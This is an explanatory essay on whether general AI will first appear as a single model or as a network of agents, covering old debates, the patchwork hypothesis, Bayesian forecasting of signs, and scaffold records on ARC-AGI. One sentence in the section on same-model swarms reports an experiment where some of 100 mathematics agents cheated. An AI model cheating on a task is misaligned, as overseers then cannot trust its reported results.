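# Signs that would show whether general AI is arriving as one model or as a network of agents

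## What are the two paths to general AI, and where does a swarm of copies belong?

General AI, more often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most forecasts about it concern when it will arrive, but a separate question is what form it will take. It might first arrive as one trained neural network that is general by itself, or as a group of AI agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. The answer matters to safety researchers because they have designed most of their methods for a single system controlled by a single developer. If a network of agents from a dozen firms became general first, no developer would have the whole network on its own computers to test. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, warns that people might not immediately recognise such a network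 as general AI.

### One job, done by one agent and by a team

Suppose a household is deciding whether to switch electricity suppliers. Someone has to add up a year's consumption from twelve monthly bills, find the available tariffs, calculate what that year would have cost on each, and write a recommendation.

A model is one trained neural network, such as a version of Claude, GPT or Gemini, that takes in text or images and outputs text. It cannot open a folder of bills or load a supplier's website by itself, so it needs software around it, usually called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold sends the model the household's request and a list of tools. When the model outputs an instruction to open the January bill, the scaffold opens the file, adds the contents to the model's next input, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs a finished recommendation. The scaffold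 also keeps notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). *Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026) gives the common definition of a harness as everything around the model that lets it operate as an agent: instructions, context management, tools, memory, execution loops and guardrails.

An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. One agent can do the household's job from start to finish.

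Suppose a housing association asks the same question about 400 flats. One agent could work through them in turn, but it would be slow, and the early flats would drop out of its context window long before it reached the last ones. An orchestrator, which is a program or model that splits a task and assigns the parts to agents, solves this. It gives forty agents ten flats each, has another agent collect the tariffs and another do the sums, and then merges the results. Moore proposes extending the word "harness" to also cover the infrastructure around a whole team of agents.

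The orchestrator's designer can run all the agents on copies of one model. Alternatively, the designer can send the scanned bills to a model trained to read documents, the tariffs to one tuned for web search and the sums to one tuned for writing code. The housing association might never notice which option the designer chose.

### Three cases

On the monolithic path, general capability first appears in a single model. Every model needs some scaffold to act, so the fair reading of "single model" is a raw model, meaning one in the simplest scaffold that lets it attempt the task.

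On the collective path, general capability first appears in a group of agents, none of them general alone. The housing association's two options correspond to two versions of this path. A same-model swarm is many copies of one model. A mixed network combines agents that run on different models and have complementary skills.

The word "first" in these definitions matters because the monolithic path would also lead, a little later, to a world full of agent teams. Once a general model exists, its owner will surely run thousands of copies together. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. In that ordering, the teams come after general AI, so they don't show how it arrived.

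"Single" refers to the model, not the number of firms. If three laboratories each trained a general model in the same month, each would be an instance of the monolithic path.

The definitions do not cover one possible case, in which a single model becomes general only inside a very elaborate scaffold, with no second agent. Such a system would fall between the two paths, and how to classify it would depend on how much of the work the scaffold did.

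### From "foom" to lumpy tasks

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a second round, held in person in June 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a summary of what Yudkowsky expected, a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. Hanson thought this unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such large steps. If progress is the sum of many small improvements by many developers, no single project gets far enough ahead to leave the others behind.

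Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, shifted the argument from speed to structure. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a collection of services, which it calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each service has a bounded task, such as interpreting a request, suggesting ways to meet it, or building, testing or monitoring a system. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can grow to cover anything people want done. Some of the products are agents, but progress does not depend on an agent that rewrites itself. The software developer Peter McCluskey described this as taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement in his review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), which contrasted the report with the picture that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had promoted.

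*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy when a few big steps account for most of the progress. Tasks are lumpy when one system that does many of them is far more efficient than many systems that do one each. The 2008 debate was about lumpy innovation, while Drexler's report was about lumpy tasks. Whether general AI arrives as one model or many depends on how lumpy tasks are, so AI could improve in small steps for a decade and still end up as one model that does everything.

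Hanson leaned towards expecting many systems, by analogy with firms. Economists find that a firm does best to make what it must coordinate tightly with its core decisions or cannot easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. This limits how large firms grow. By the same reasoning, an AI system should do a subtask itself when specifying it for another system would take more work than doing it.

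The critics whom Hanson quotes thought this would usually be the case. One of them argued that many complex tasks do not break into separable parts, and that if many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to put those faculties in one place. The housing association's job illustrates the second point. The agent that reads bills, the one that reads tariffs and the one that writes the recommendation all need to understand ordinary language, and a model that understands it well already has most of what it needs to do all three jobs. Developments since 2019 support the critics on this point. Separate systems then supplied translation and image recognition, two of Drexler's examples of AI services, but a single GPT or Gemini model now does both.

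### The patchwork argument

Tomašev and colleagues make the most careful recent case for the collective path. Their patchwork hypothesis is that general capability first appears in a group of agents that individually lack it but have complementary skills and "affordances" (the tools and access each agent has). They present this as a neglected possibility that deserves preparation, and they say their framework concerns a future large-scale network rather than today's. They give three reasons for the hypothesis.

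The first is that each model's skills are uneven. The same model can reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then fail at something trivial. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents could not complete long tasks, since most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software work. A model's time horizon is the longest task it usually completes, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The three-hour figure describes 2025, and as of December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So a group of agents is no longer needed just to get past three hours. Unevenness could still be a reason to use a group, because a model can have a very long horizon in software and still be poor at something else.

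The second support is the scaffold, which developers usually write for a particular domain. They fill it with that domain's knowledge and make the agent reason in the domain's usual order. This helps the agent within the domain but can make it worse at other work, so two agents on the same model may end up good at different things.

Cost is the third reason to expect a network of agents. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. This demand produces many specialised agents, and routers, which are programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

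Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, takes up the same idea with a tool from game theory, the coalitional skill game. In such a game each agent *i* has a set of skills *S*ᵢ and each task requires a set of skills *R*. A group can do the task if its members' skills together cover the requirement:

*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ ⊇ *R*

The collective path is then the situation in which the group's combined set covers what general intelligence requires and no single *S*ᵢ does.

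Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to find the trends, and Agent A combines the results. Together they produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. But B's advantage is a search tool and D's is the ability to run code, so a developer could quickly remove both differences by giving one agent both tools. C specialises in parsing documents. The example would show that a group can do something a single model can't only if C's skill came from special training and the best general model could not match it.

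The argument from cost has a similar gap. It explains why firms would run many models, but not why those models together could do something that the best single model cannot. A thriving market for cheap specialists could exist alongside a general model that costs too much to use for routine work such as processing invoices. Cost affects which path comes first only if it also shifts development money away from the next big general model and towards specialists and coordination.

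On this account, how quickly a patchwork might form depends on the cost of connecting agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find each other's skills and pass work along. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse. If it becomes nearly free, general capability could build up gradually or arrive abruptly with a better orchestrator, though Tomašev and colleagues allow that it might not need a central orchestrator. They would also count a network that hires people for narrow jobs as general AI in a weaker sense, so long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

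### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), part of a group around Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, take a more sweeping version of the collective view. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of one giant mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue from history that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not grasp their effect on the whole economy. They say each jump produced a new social unit and left the individual brain much as it was, and that AI should follow the same pattern.

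They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an argument among several points of view in their written reasoning, and that amplifying this conversation raises accuracy. It is risky to treat this finding as evidence for the collective path, because the argument still takes place within one network. If a debate inside one model's output counted as a society, every capable model would be a society, and no observation could ever favour the monolithic path.

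The latest statement of the view is *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a September essay from the DeepMind Institute, a Google publishing platform that says its pieces express their authors' ideas and not Google's official position. The essay holds that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, it describes an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, places the network's intelligence in the scaffold's rules, precedents and feedback, and says that a good harness can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter. The society it describes also includes people and institutions, which makes it broader than the patchwork. This also makes it harder to test, because people with good tools could already do what people can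 do.

By October the argument had reached the general press. Giansiracusa (2026) wrote in *Time*, in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, that the frontier lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) took the other side in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubting that large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

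### The Bitter Lesson

The main argument against the collective view predates all of these essays. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), described a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a general method that uses more computation overtakes it by a wide margin. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game, and the same thing happened later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton saw search and learning as the two methods that could grow with computation without apparent limit.

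A designer who assigns one agent to read, another to calculate and a third to check is also building an understanding of the problem into the system. Evans and colleagues propose drawing more such blueprints for AI from research on human teams, including its findings on hierarchy and division of labour. Sutton's history suggests that the next model trained with more computation will not need the blueprint. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to Drexler's services in a comment that Hanson quotes. Shah said the lesson of deep learning is that a system trained end to end, from raw input to final result, beats a structured one whenever end-to-end training is possible.

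Shah also conceded that structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. Shah therefore expected Drexler's services to come before a monolithic agent, but to do worse than it at most tasks afterwards. The collective path depends only on which comes first, so someone can accept the Bitter Lesson as a claim about which approach wins in the end and still think that a patchwork will become general a year or two earlier. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a group of today's models is far enough ahead of the best single one to become general before the next single model does. Hanson instead replied to Shah that even the best machine-learning systems contain a lot of structure and that systems of much larger scope will need more.

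Sutton's argument counts against a mixed network in which people designed the division of labour, but not against a swarm of copies that explore a problem in parallel. The swarm is doing search, which is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The argument also doesn't count against coordination that the agents learned in training.

### Where the copies belong

Same-model swarms are common because the computers that train a large model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. It is harder to say which path such a swarm belongs to, and the paper by Tomašev and colleagues supports both answers. They note as an advantage that digital agents "may be copies or instances of a single base model", since that reduces the chance of conflicting aims within the group. Yet their argument for expecting a patchwork relies on agents having complementary skills, and copies have the same skills.

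In the skill game, a thousand copies of a model cover exactly what one copy covers, because the union of a set with itself is the same set. The argument from cost doesn't apply to copies either, because a swarm of frontier models contains no cheap specialists. Of the three supports, only the scaffold still applies, since one copy can hold the bills while another holds the tariffs, and each can have different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues name three bottlenecks that a group can get around: limited context windows, specialised training data and restricted tool access. Copies help with context windows and tool access but not with training data, because every copy has the same gaps in its training.

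Those who count swarms as collective can reply that copies do not stay alike. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent with a hard problem can start new copies, differentiate them, give them subtasks and recombine the results. Roles can also appear without planning. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents working on mathematics problems developed specialised roles, and some of them cheated. The skill game also treats a skill as something an agent either has or lacks, but in practice a model may succeed at a step one time in twenty. Sixty independent tries at that step would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and a reliable check could pick it out.

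The matter stays in dispute partly because that last calculation gives the same result whether sixty copies try once each or one copy tries sixty times. If one agent with the swarm's whole computation budget could do the same work in sequence, the swarm is a faster way to run a model that already had the capability, and it belongs with the monolithic path. If one agent could not, because the copies gain something from exchanging results that it cannot get by working longer, the group has a capability that its members lack and counts as collective. There is some evidence for the second case. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a task that a team of communicating copies solves reliably and no single agent solves.

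Where a swarm belongs may also depend on the purpose of the classification. For predicting who will have general AI first, it makes sense to group a swarm with the monolithic path, because whoever trains the best model also has the best swarm, and one new model upgrades every member at once. A safety tester has reason to group it with the collective path, since a test of one copy may miss what a thousand do together. A mixed network fits the collective path for both purposes, because its skills come from several models, often from several firms, and no single developer could build or test it alone.

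## What makes an observation good evidence for one path over another?

General AI could arrive as a single model, a same-model swarm or a mixed network, and how strongly an event favors one of these paths depends on how likely the event was on each. For example, a start-up's team of agents might take first place on a leaderboard, and a month later a laboratory might release a model that beats the team by itself. If either event would have happened on any path, it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one, however impressive it is.

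### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two hypotheses A and B and an observation E, it can take this form, where P(A | E) means the probability of A given E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds of A over B equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds express what the forecaster believed before the observation, and the posterior odds express what the forecaster should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. An event with a 2 per cent chance under A and a 1 per cent chance under B doubles the odds of A, while an event with a 90 per cent chance under both leaves the odds unchanged.

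With three hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then divides each product by the sum of all three products so that the results add up to 1.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts at 50 per cent for a single model, 30 per cent for a same-model swarm and 20 per cent for a mixed network. The forecaster then watches whether an outside scaffold, meaning one from a firm that did not train the model inside it, holds the record on a particular hard benchmark for six months. The forecaster puts the chance of this at only 10 per cent on the single-model path, because new models would keep overtaking anything built around old ones. The chance is 20 per cent on the swarm path and 50 per cent on the mixed path, where a firm that can combine several laboratories' models has an advantage over each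 laboratory.

If the scaffold holds the record, the products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, which add up to 0.21. Dividing each by that total gives about 24, 29 and 48 per cent. The odds of a single model against a mixed network were 5 to 2, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of one fifth makes them 1 to 2. If the scaffold does not hold the record, the forecaster multiplies by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 instead, and the final probabilities are about 57, 30 and 13 per cent.

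Another sign is rising downloads of agent frameworks (software for building agents). People will build agents whichever path leads to general AI, so the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. Seeing downloads rise would therefore barely change the forecaster's estimate of how likely each path is.

| Invented example | Single model | Same-model swarm | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
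| Before any observation | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Outside scaffold holds the record | 24% | 29% | 48% |
| Outside scaffold does not hold it | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Framework downloads rise | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Framework downloads do not rise | 56% | 33% | 11% |

The record distinguishes single models from mixed networks, but it hardly affects the middle column, so evidence about swarms has to come from another sign.

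The two possible updates also have to balance. The forecaster had a 21 per cent chance of moving up to 48 per cent for a mixed network and a 79 per cent chance of moving down to 13, and the weighted average of the two is the original 20. So a forecaster who expects next year's news to favour mixed networks on average should raise the estimate today. Prices on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, roughly follow this rule. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, compared prices before and after about 2,000 developments and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average before.

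The probabilities that go into this arithmetic are judgements. One way to make them less arbitrary is to describe each path in detail before looking for signs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* does this for the neighbouring question of whether general AI will come soon or late. It describes a slow scenario and a fast one, and uses the differences between them as the signs to watch. Most of those signs lack thresholds (one is whether a new model "consistently wows people"), so two readers could disagree about whether a sign had appeared in a given year. The essay also concedes that the most important difference, how much AI speeds up AI research, may not be visible outside the laboratories. The difference between one model and a network of agents could be hidden too, since a laboratory need not disclose which of these its strongest internal system is.

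### What a sign is worth in advance

A likelihood ratio leaves out how likely the sign is to appear. An event that would multiply the odds by 100 is a poor thing to watch for if it will almost certainly never happen. Dai and colleagues therefore use a measure called the value of information, or VOI, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer to a question should remove on average:

VOI = H(*p*) − *q* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)

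Here *p* is the forecaster's current probability for the main question, *q* is the chance that the answer to the smaller question is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the forecaster's probabilities for the main question after a yes and after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*)

It equals 1 bit when the forecaster is at 50 per cent and 0 when the forecaster is certain.

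The same calculation works with three cases. In the invented example, the forecaster starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the outside scaffold held the record reduces this to 1.40 bits on average, a VOI of about 0.09 bits. Learning whether framework downloads rose is worth 0.004 bits, less than a twentieth as much. If the scaffold did hold the record, uncertainty rises slightly because the three cases become closer to equally likely. That answer is still informative because it changes which case the forecaster considers most likely.

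### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic method the Forecasting Research Institute used to look for high-value questions. The institute tried it on another long-range question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that links earlier events to a later outcome and gives the factor by which each event would change the outcome's probability.

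The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on short-range questions, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that were at least 10 per cent likely by a near date such as 2030 and would change that probability a lot. They picked the best one, added detail, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over duller, more likely ones, even though a low probability reduces an event's VOI.

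Question writers turned the results into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters scored each one in about a minute, and the researchers used these scores, with other criteria, to choose 13 questions for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. For each question, forecasters estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of extinction if it were. The researchers calculated the value of information (VOI) from these estimates and divided it by the largest value possible for that forecaster, because a forecaster who is already nearly certain can't learn much from any answer.

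Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question, on whether AI would cause more than a million deaths and the world would respond ineffectively, scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum, while most questions scored under 1 per cent.

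Those figures are a useful check on the invented example, in which the benchmark record removes about 6 per cent of the forecaster's uncertainty. Early signs of extinction in 2100 may well be weaker than early signs of the form general AI will take, because 2100 is further away. Even so, a forecaster who finds a sign this strong in a single leaderboard should ask whether the likelihoods they assigned are too far apart.

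The trial was small, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings. Most of the second-highest score came from one forecaster, who gave an event only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening but said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold. The results also depended on who was judging. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger found largely different questions informative. Believers in the Bitter Lesson and believers in the patchwork would probably differ in the same way. For such disputes, McCaslin and colleagues offer a second score, the value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people.

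### Overstating the evidence

Suppose the outside scaffold holds the record on three leaderboards and the forecaster updates three times with the same numbers. The probability of a mixed network rises to 90 per cent and that of a single model falls to 2 per cent. But if all three leaderboards test the same few models on similar problems, a scaffold that wins on one will usually win on the others. If they always agree, the second and third results add no information, and the probability of a mixed network should stay at 48 per cent.

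The second result's weight as evidence depends on how probable it is on each path *given the first*. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the second leaderboard raises the probability of the mixed network from 48 to 50 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues faced the same problem and asked their superforecasters to judge four of the best questions in combination. Seven of them considered all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers. If all four answers were yes, their average estimate of the risk would rise by a factor of 10.7. Multiplying the average factors for the four separate questions gives more than 1,000. That comparison exaggerates the effect of dependence, because one forecaster's hundredfold update inflates one of the separate averages. Still, a factor of 1,000 would have been impossible, because the group's average starting estimate was close to 1 per cent and a probability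 cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Choosing the sign after seeing the result is a subtler error. In the invented example, an outside scaffold has a 10 per cent chance of holding any particular record on the single-model path. Across twenty independent benchmarks, the chance that an outside scaffold holds at least one record is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. On the mixed path, the chance is nearly 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio for "an outside scaffold holds a record somewhere" is therefore close to 1, so a person who scans twenty leaderboards and reports the one record they find has almost no evidence for either path. To avoid this error, the forecaster has to name the benchmark before looking at the results.

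Dai and colleagues measured how much easier signs are to find in hindsight. They gave eight AI models 293 Polymarket questions and had each model propose, for each one, a smaller question that would resolve within a 30-day window. They then measured how far the original question's market price moved when the smaller question resolved. The movement averaged 0.016 bits for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.007 bits for a moment chosen at random. The most informative moment in each window, picked afterwards, averaged 0.129 bits, eight times the best model's score. Some of that is noise, because the largest price movement in a month may have had no good reason. The same kind of noise misleads anyone who looks back over a year of AI news and picks the most telling event.

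Some measures are weak evidence because companies have reason to inflate them. A start-up that sells software for coordinating agents can choose the benchmark, the rival system and the budget for its own comparison. If it would announce a victory with probability 0.9 whichever path AI was taking, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours no path. A laboratory that sells access to one large model has a similar reason to favour the single model. *Forecasting AGI*, which compares predictions of when general AI will arrive, suggests that OpenAI might announce general AI as a marketing move, so bets on such an announcement would overstate the chance that it had actually arrived.

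Some evidence suggests that announcements are generally poor signs. GPT-5.4 came third of the eight models in the Polymarket test, but its questions did little to improve other forecasters' accuracy. Dai and colleagues found that many of its high-scoring questions concerned public announcements or statements of intent, where concrete actions would have been stronger evidence. It is therefore better to rely on results from someone who sells none of the systems being tested. Statements against a company's own interest also deserve more weight. If a laboratory reports that its model performs better with another firm's scaffold than with its own, it has little reason to say so unless it is true.

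### From a vague sign to a question

A usable question needs a date, a threshold, and a source for the answer. In *AI Singularity Props*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, a user proposed betting on whether "multiple LLMs tied together" would become more common. A bot turned this into a claim that at least three of four named laboratories would release public reasoning systems made of several language models before 2027. The new version has a date and a threshold, but it does not distinguish copies of one model from different models. Laboratories might well release such products on all three paths, so the result would not be very informative about which path AI is taking.

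Small differences in wording can change how informative a question is. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, Polymarket users bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Two of the models that Dai and colleagues tested proposed nearly identical smaller questions. One was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether a suspect would be arrested and formally charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after bettors had already taken the news into account, so the stricter question captured only 0.002 bits.

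McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers draft several versions of each idea and look for cases where the answer would be technically yes but wrong in spirit, or the reverse. Applied to the benchmark record, their approach might give this first draft:

*On 31 December 2027, will the public leaderboard of benchmark X show that a system from a firm that did not train its underlying model has held first place for the previous 180 days?*

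The question could produce a false yes if the laboratories lost interest in the benchmark and stopped submitting, leaving an old scaffold on top. It should therefore count only if at least two leading laboratories have entered their newest models during those 180 days. The scaffold might also win by spending a hundred times as much, so the question should require a lead of some fixed number of points at equal cost. A false no could occur if a laboratory bought the winning start-up in the fifth month, so the question should fix ownership at the date of submission. To separate swarms from mixed networks, a companion question could require the winning system to run on models from more than one developer. Combining conditions with "and" makes the sign stronger but rarer, and VOI shows whether the trade is worth making.

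This work is slow, and McCaslin and colleagues say the labour is the main drawback of their method. Software may automate some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI research agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later.

### Existing forecasts

No public forecast appears to address directly whether general AI will come first as one model or as many. In 2026, Metaculus, a platform that pools volunteers' predictions, had about twenty questions on AGI. They cover when it will arrive (the median for the first general AI system was November 2030), whether a company or a government project will build it, and what the economy will look like five years later, but not how it will be structured. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* lists about twenty possible traits, ranging from quantum hardware to the involvement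 of a humanoid robot, but doesn't include whether it will be one model or many.

Several forecasting questions assume one path by defining general AI as a single system. The criteria for a general AI system on Manifold, which copy those of Metaculus, require a unified system and rule out one "cobbled together" from parts that specialise in different tasks. Another Manifold market, on whether AGI will come from a firm that mainly sells access to its models, defines AGI as a single model. The date of November 2030 is therefore a forecast only for a unified system. If a network of specialised agents became general in 2029, the question would stay open. It is unclear whether the "unified" requirement would also exclude a swarm of identical copies, since no copy specialises until the orchestrator gives it a role.

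If the first AGI is a system of several models, the answer to Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* depends on the design of whichever model does most of the reasoning and planning. The market stood at 51 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how likely a multi-model system is.

The nearest thing to a forecast is Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*, which had a deadline of July 2026 and stood at 89 per cent with only three traders. A yes required two or more collaborating agents to beat the best single model on any recognised benchmark, and a blog post was sufficient proof. This repeats the error of the twenty benchmarks. The terms also set no limit on cost and did not distinguish copies of one model from different models, so a forecaster should expect a yes whichever of the three paths AI takes.

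The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 AI researchers, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Their doubt about scaling doesn't show that they expect AGI to come from a network of agents. A researcher could expect it to come from a single model of some new kind, or expect the same obstacles to stop a network of language models.

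The forecasting platform Metaculus could easily run a second version of its question on the first general AI system, leaving out the word "unified" and the explanation of that word. If forecasters gave the same date for both versions, it would mean they expect a single system to arrive first, or a patchwork of systems to arrive only slightly earlier. If they gave a date two years earlier for the looser version, the difference would be the first public estimate of how much sooner a patchwork might arrive.

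## Are record results held by raw models or by scaffolds?

A benchmark score always comes from a model and a scaffold together, so a leaderboard alone can't show which of the two deserves the credit. To find out, an evaluator can run the same model twice, once in the best available scaffold and once as a raw model. The scaffold gap is the difference between the two scores at equal cost. For a model *m* with a budget of *c* dollars per task, it is

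G(*m*, *c*) = max S(*m*, *s*, *c*) − S(*m*, *s*₀, *c*)

where S is the score, *s*₀ is the simplest scaffold that lets the model attempt the task, and the maximum runs over all scaffolds *s*.

If groups of agents will become general before any single model does, software that combines models should already be beating the best raw models on some hard tests. But a large gap isn't enough evidence of this, because a scaffold around one model can also produce it.

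### Measuring the gap fairly

The raw model and the scaffold have to be compared using equal compute, because a scaffold can raise a score just by using more. A program that generates twenty answers from a model and submits the most common one will often beat a single answer, but the raw model might do as well if given twenty times as long to reason.

A fair comparison also requires an equal number of attempts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a scaffold for a set of puzzle games. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game, and plan its moves inside the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with Schema and 13.33 per cent with the official scaffold. But the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with the model at a higher reasoning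 setting, and kept the better result. A system that wins a game half the time would win 75 per cent of games if it could replay its losses once. The second attempt explains only a little of Schema's gain, since it would raise a 13 per cent win rate to about 25 per cent.

A bigger problem is that Schema's games were public. Anyone designing a scaffold could have studied them first and written in hints, and a model's developer could have trained on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an earlier round of the same test series, explains that the organisers report top scores only on withheld tasks to reduce both risks.

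Even when a raw model and a scaffolded one are compared fairly, the gap between them is hard to interpret in points, because ten points may be a small improvement on one test and a large one on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the scaffold. Suppose that on some test every tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points. A scaffold that adds 10 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2.

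Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains from techniques including prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Those figures describe the models of 2023, but expressing gains as equivalent training computation is still useful because it allows a scaffold's higher score to be converted into a lead in time. If developers increased training computation fivefold each year and nothing else changed, a scaffold with a fivefold gain would be a year ahead of the raw models. In practice training methods also improve, which shortens the lead. A cruder measure that avoids these assumptions is the number of days until a raw model matches the scaffold's score.

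### Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, are the best place to count the records held by raw models and by scaffolds, because the ARC Prize Foundation runs both on hidden tasks and publishes what they cost. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task was solved by at least two members of the public with no training.

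On 20 November 2025 Poetiq, a small company, announced that its scaffold had taken the record. ARC Prize then confirmed a score of 54 per cent on its semi-private tasks, at $30.57 per task, as TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported. The previous record holder, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45 per cent at $77.16 per task. Deep Think is a version of Google's model that uses far more computation on each answer. Poetiq used Gemini 3 Pro as its base model, without retraining it. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* says the scaffold has the model generate, criticise, refine and verify an answer in a loop.

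The size of Poetiq's achievement depends on the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored about 31 per cent for less than a dollar a task, and Poetiq scored 23 points more at nearly forty times the cost. The best ordinary commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a task. Deep Think is the fairest comparison because Google had also spent heavily to get more out of its own model. Poetiq beat it by nine points for 40 per cent of the money, so an outside firm had used a Gemini model better than Google did.

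Poetiq's lead lasted three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and at its highest reasoning setting the model scored 52.9 per cent for $1.90 a task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. That was about one point below Poetiq's score, at a sixteenth of the cost. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro took the record with 54.2 per cent, at about half of Poetiq's price.

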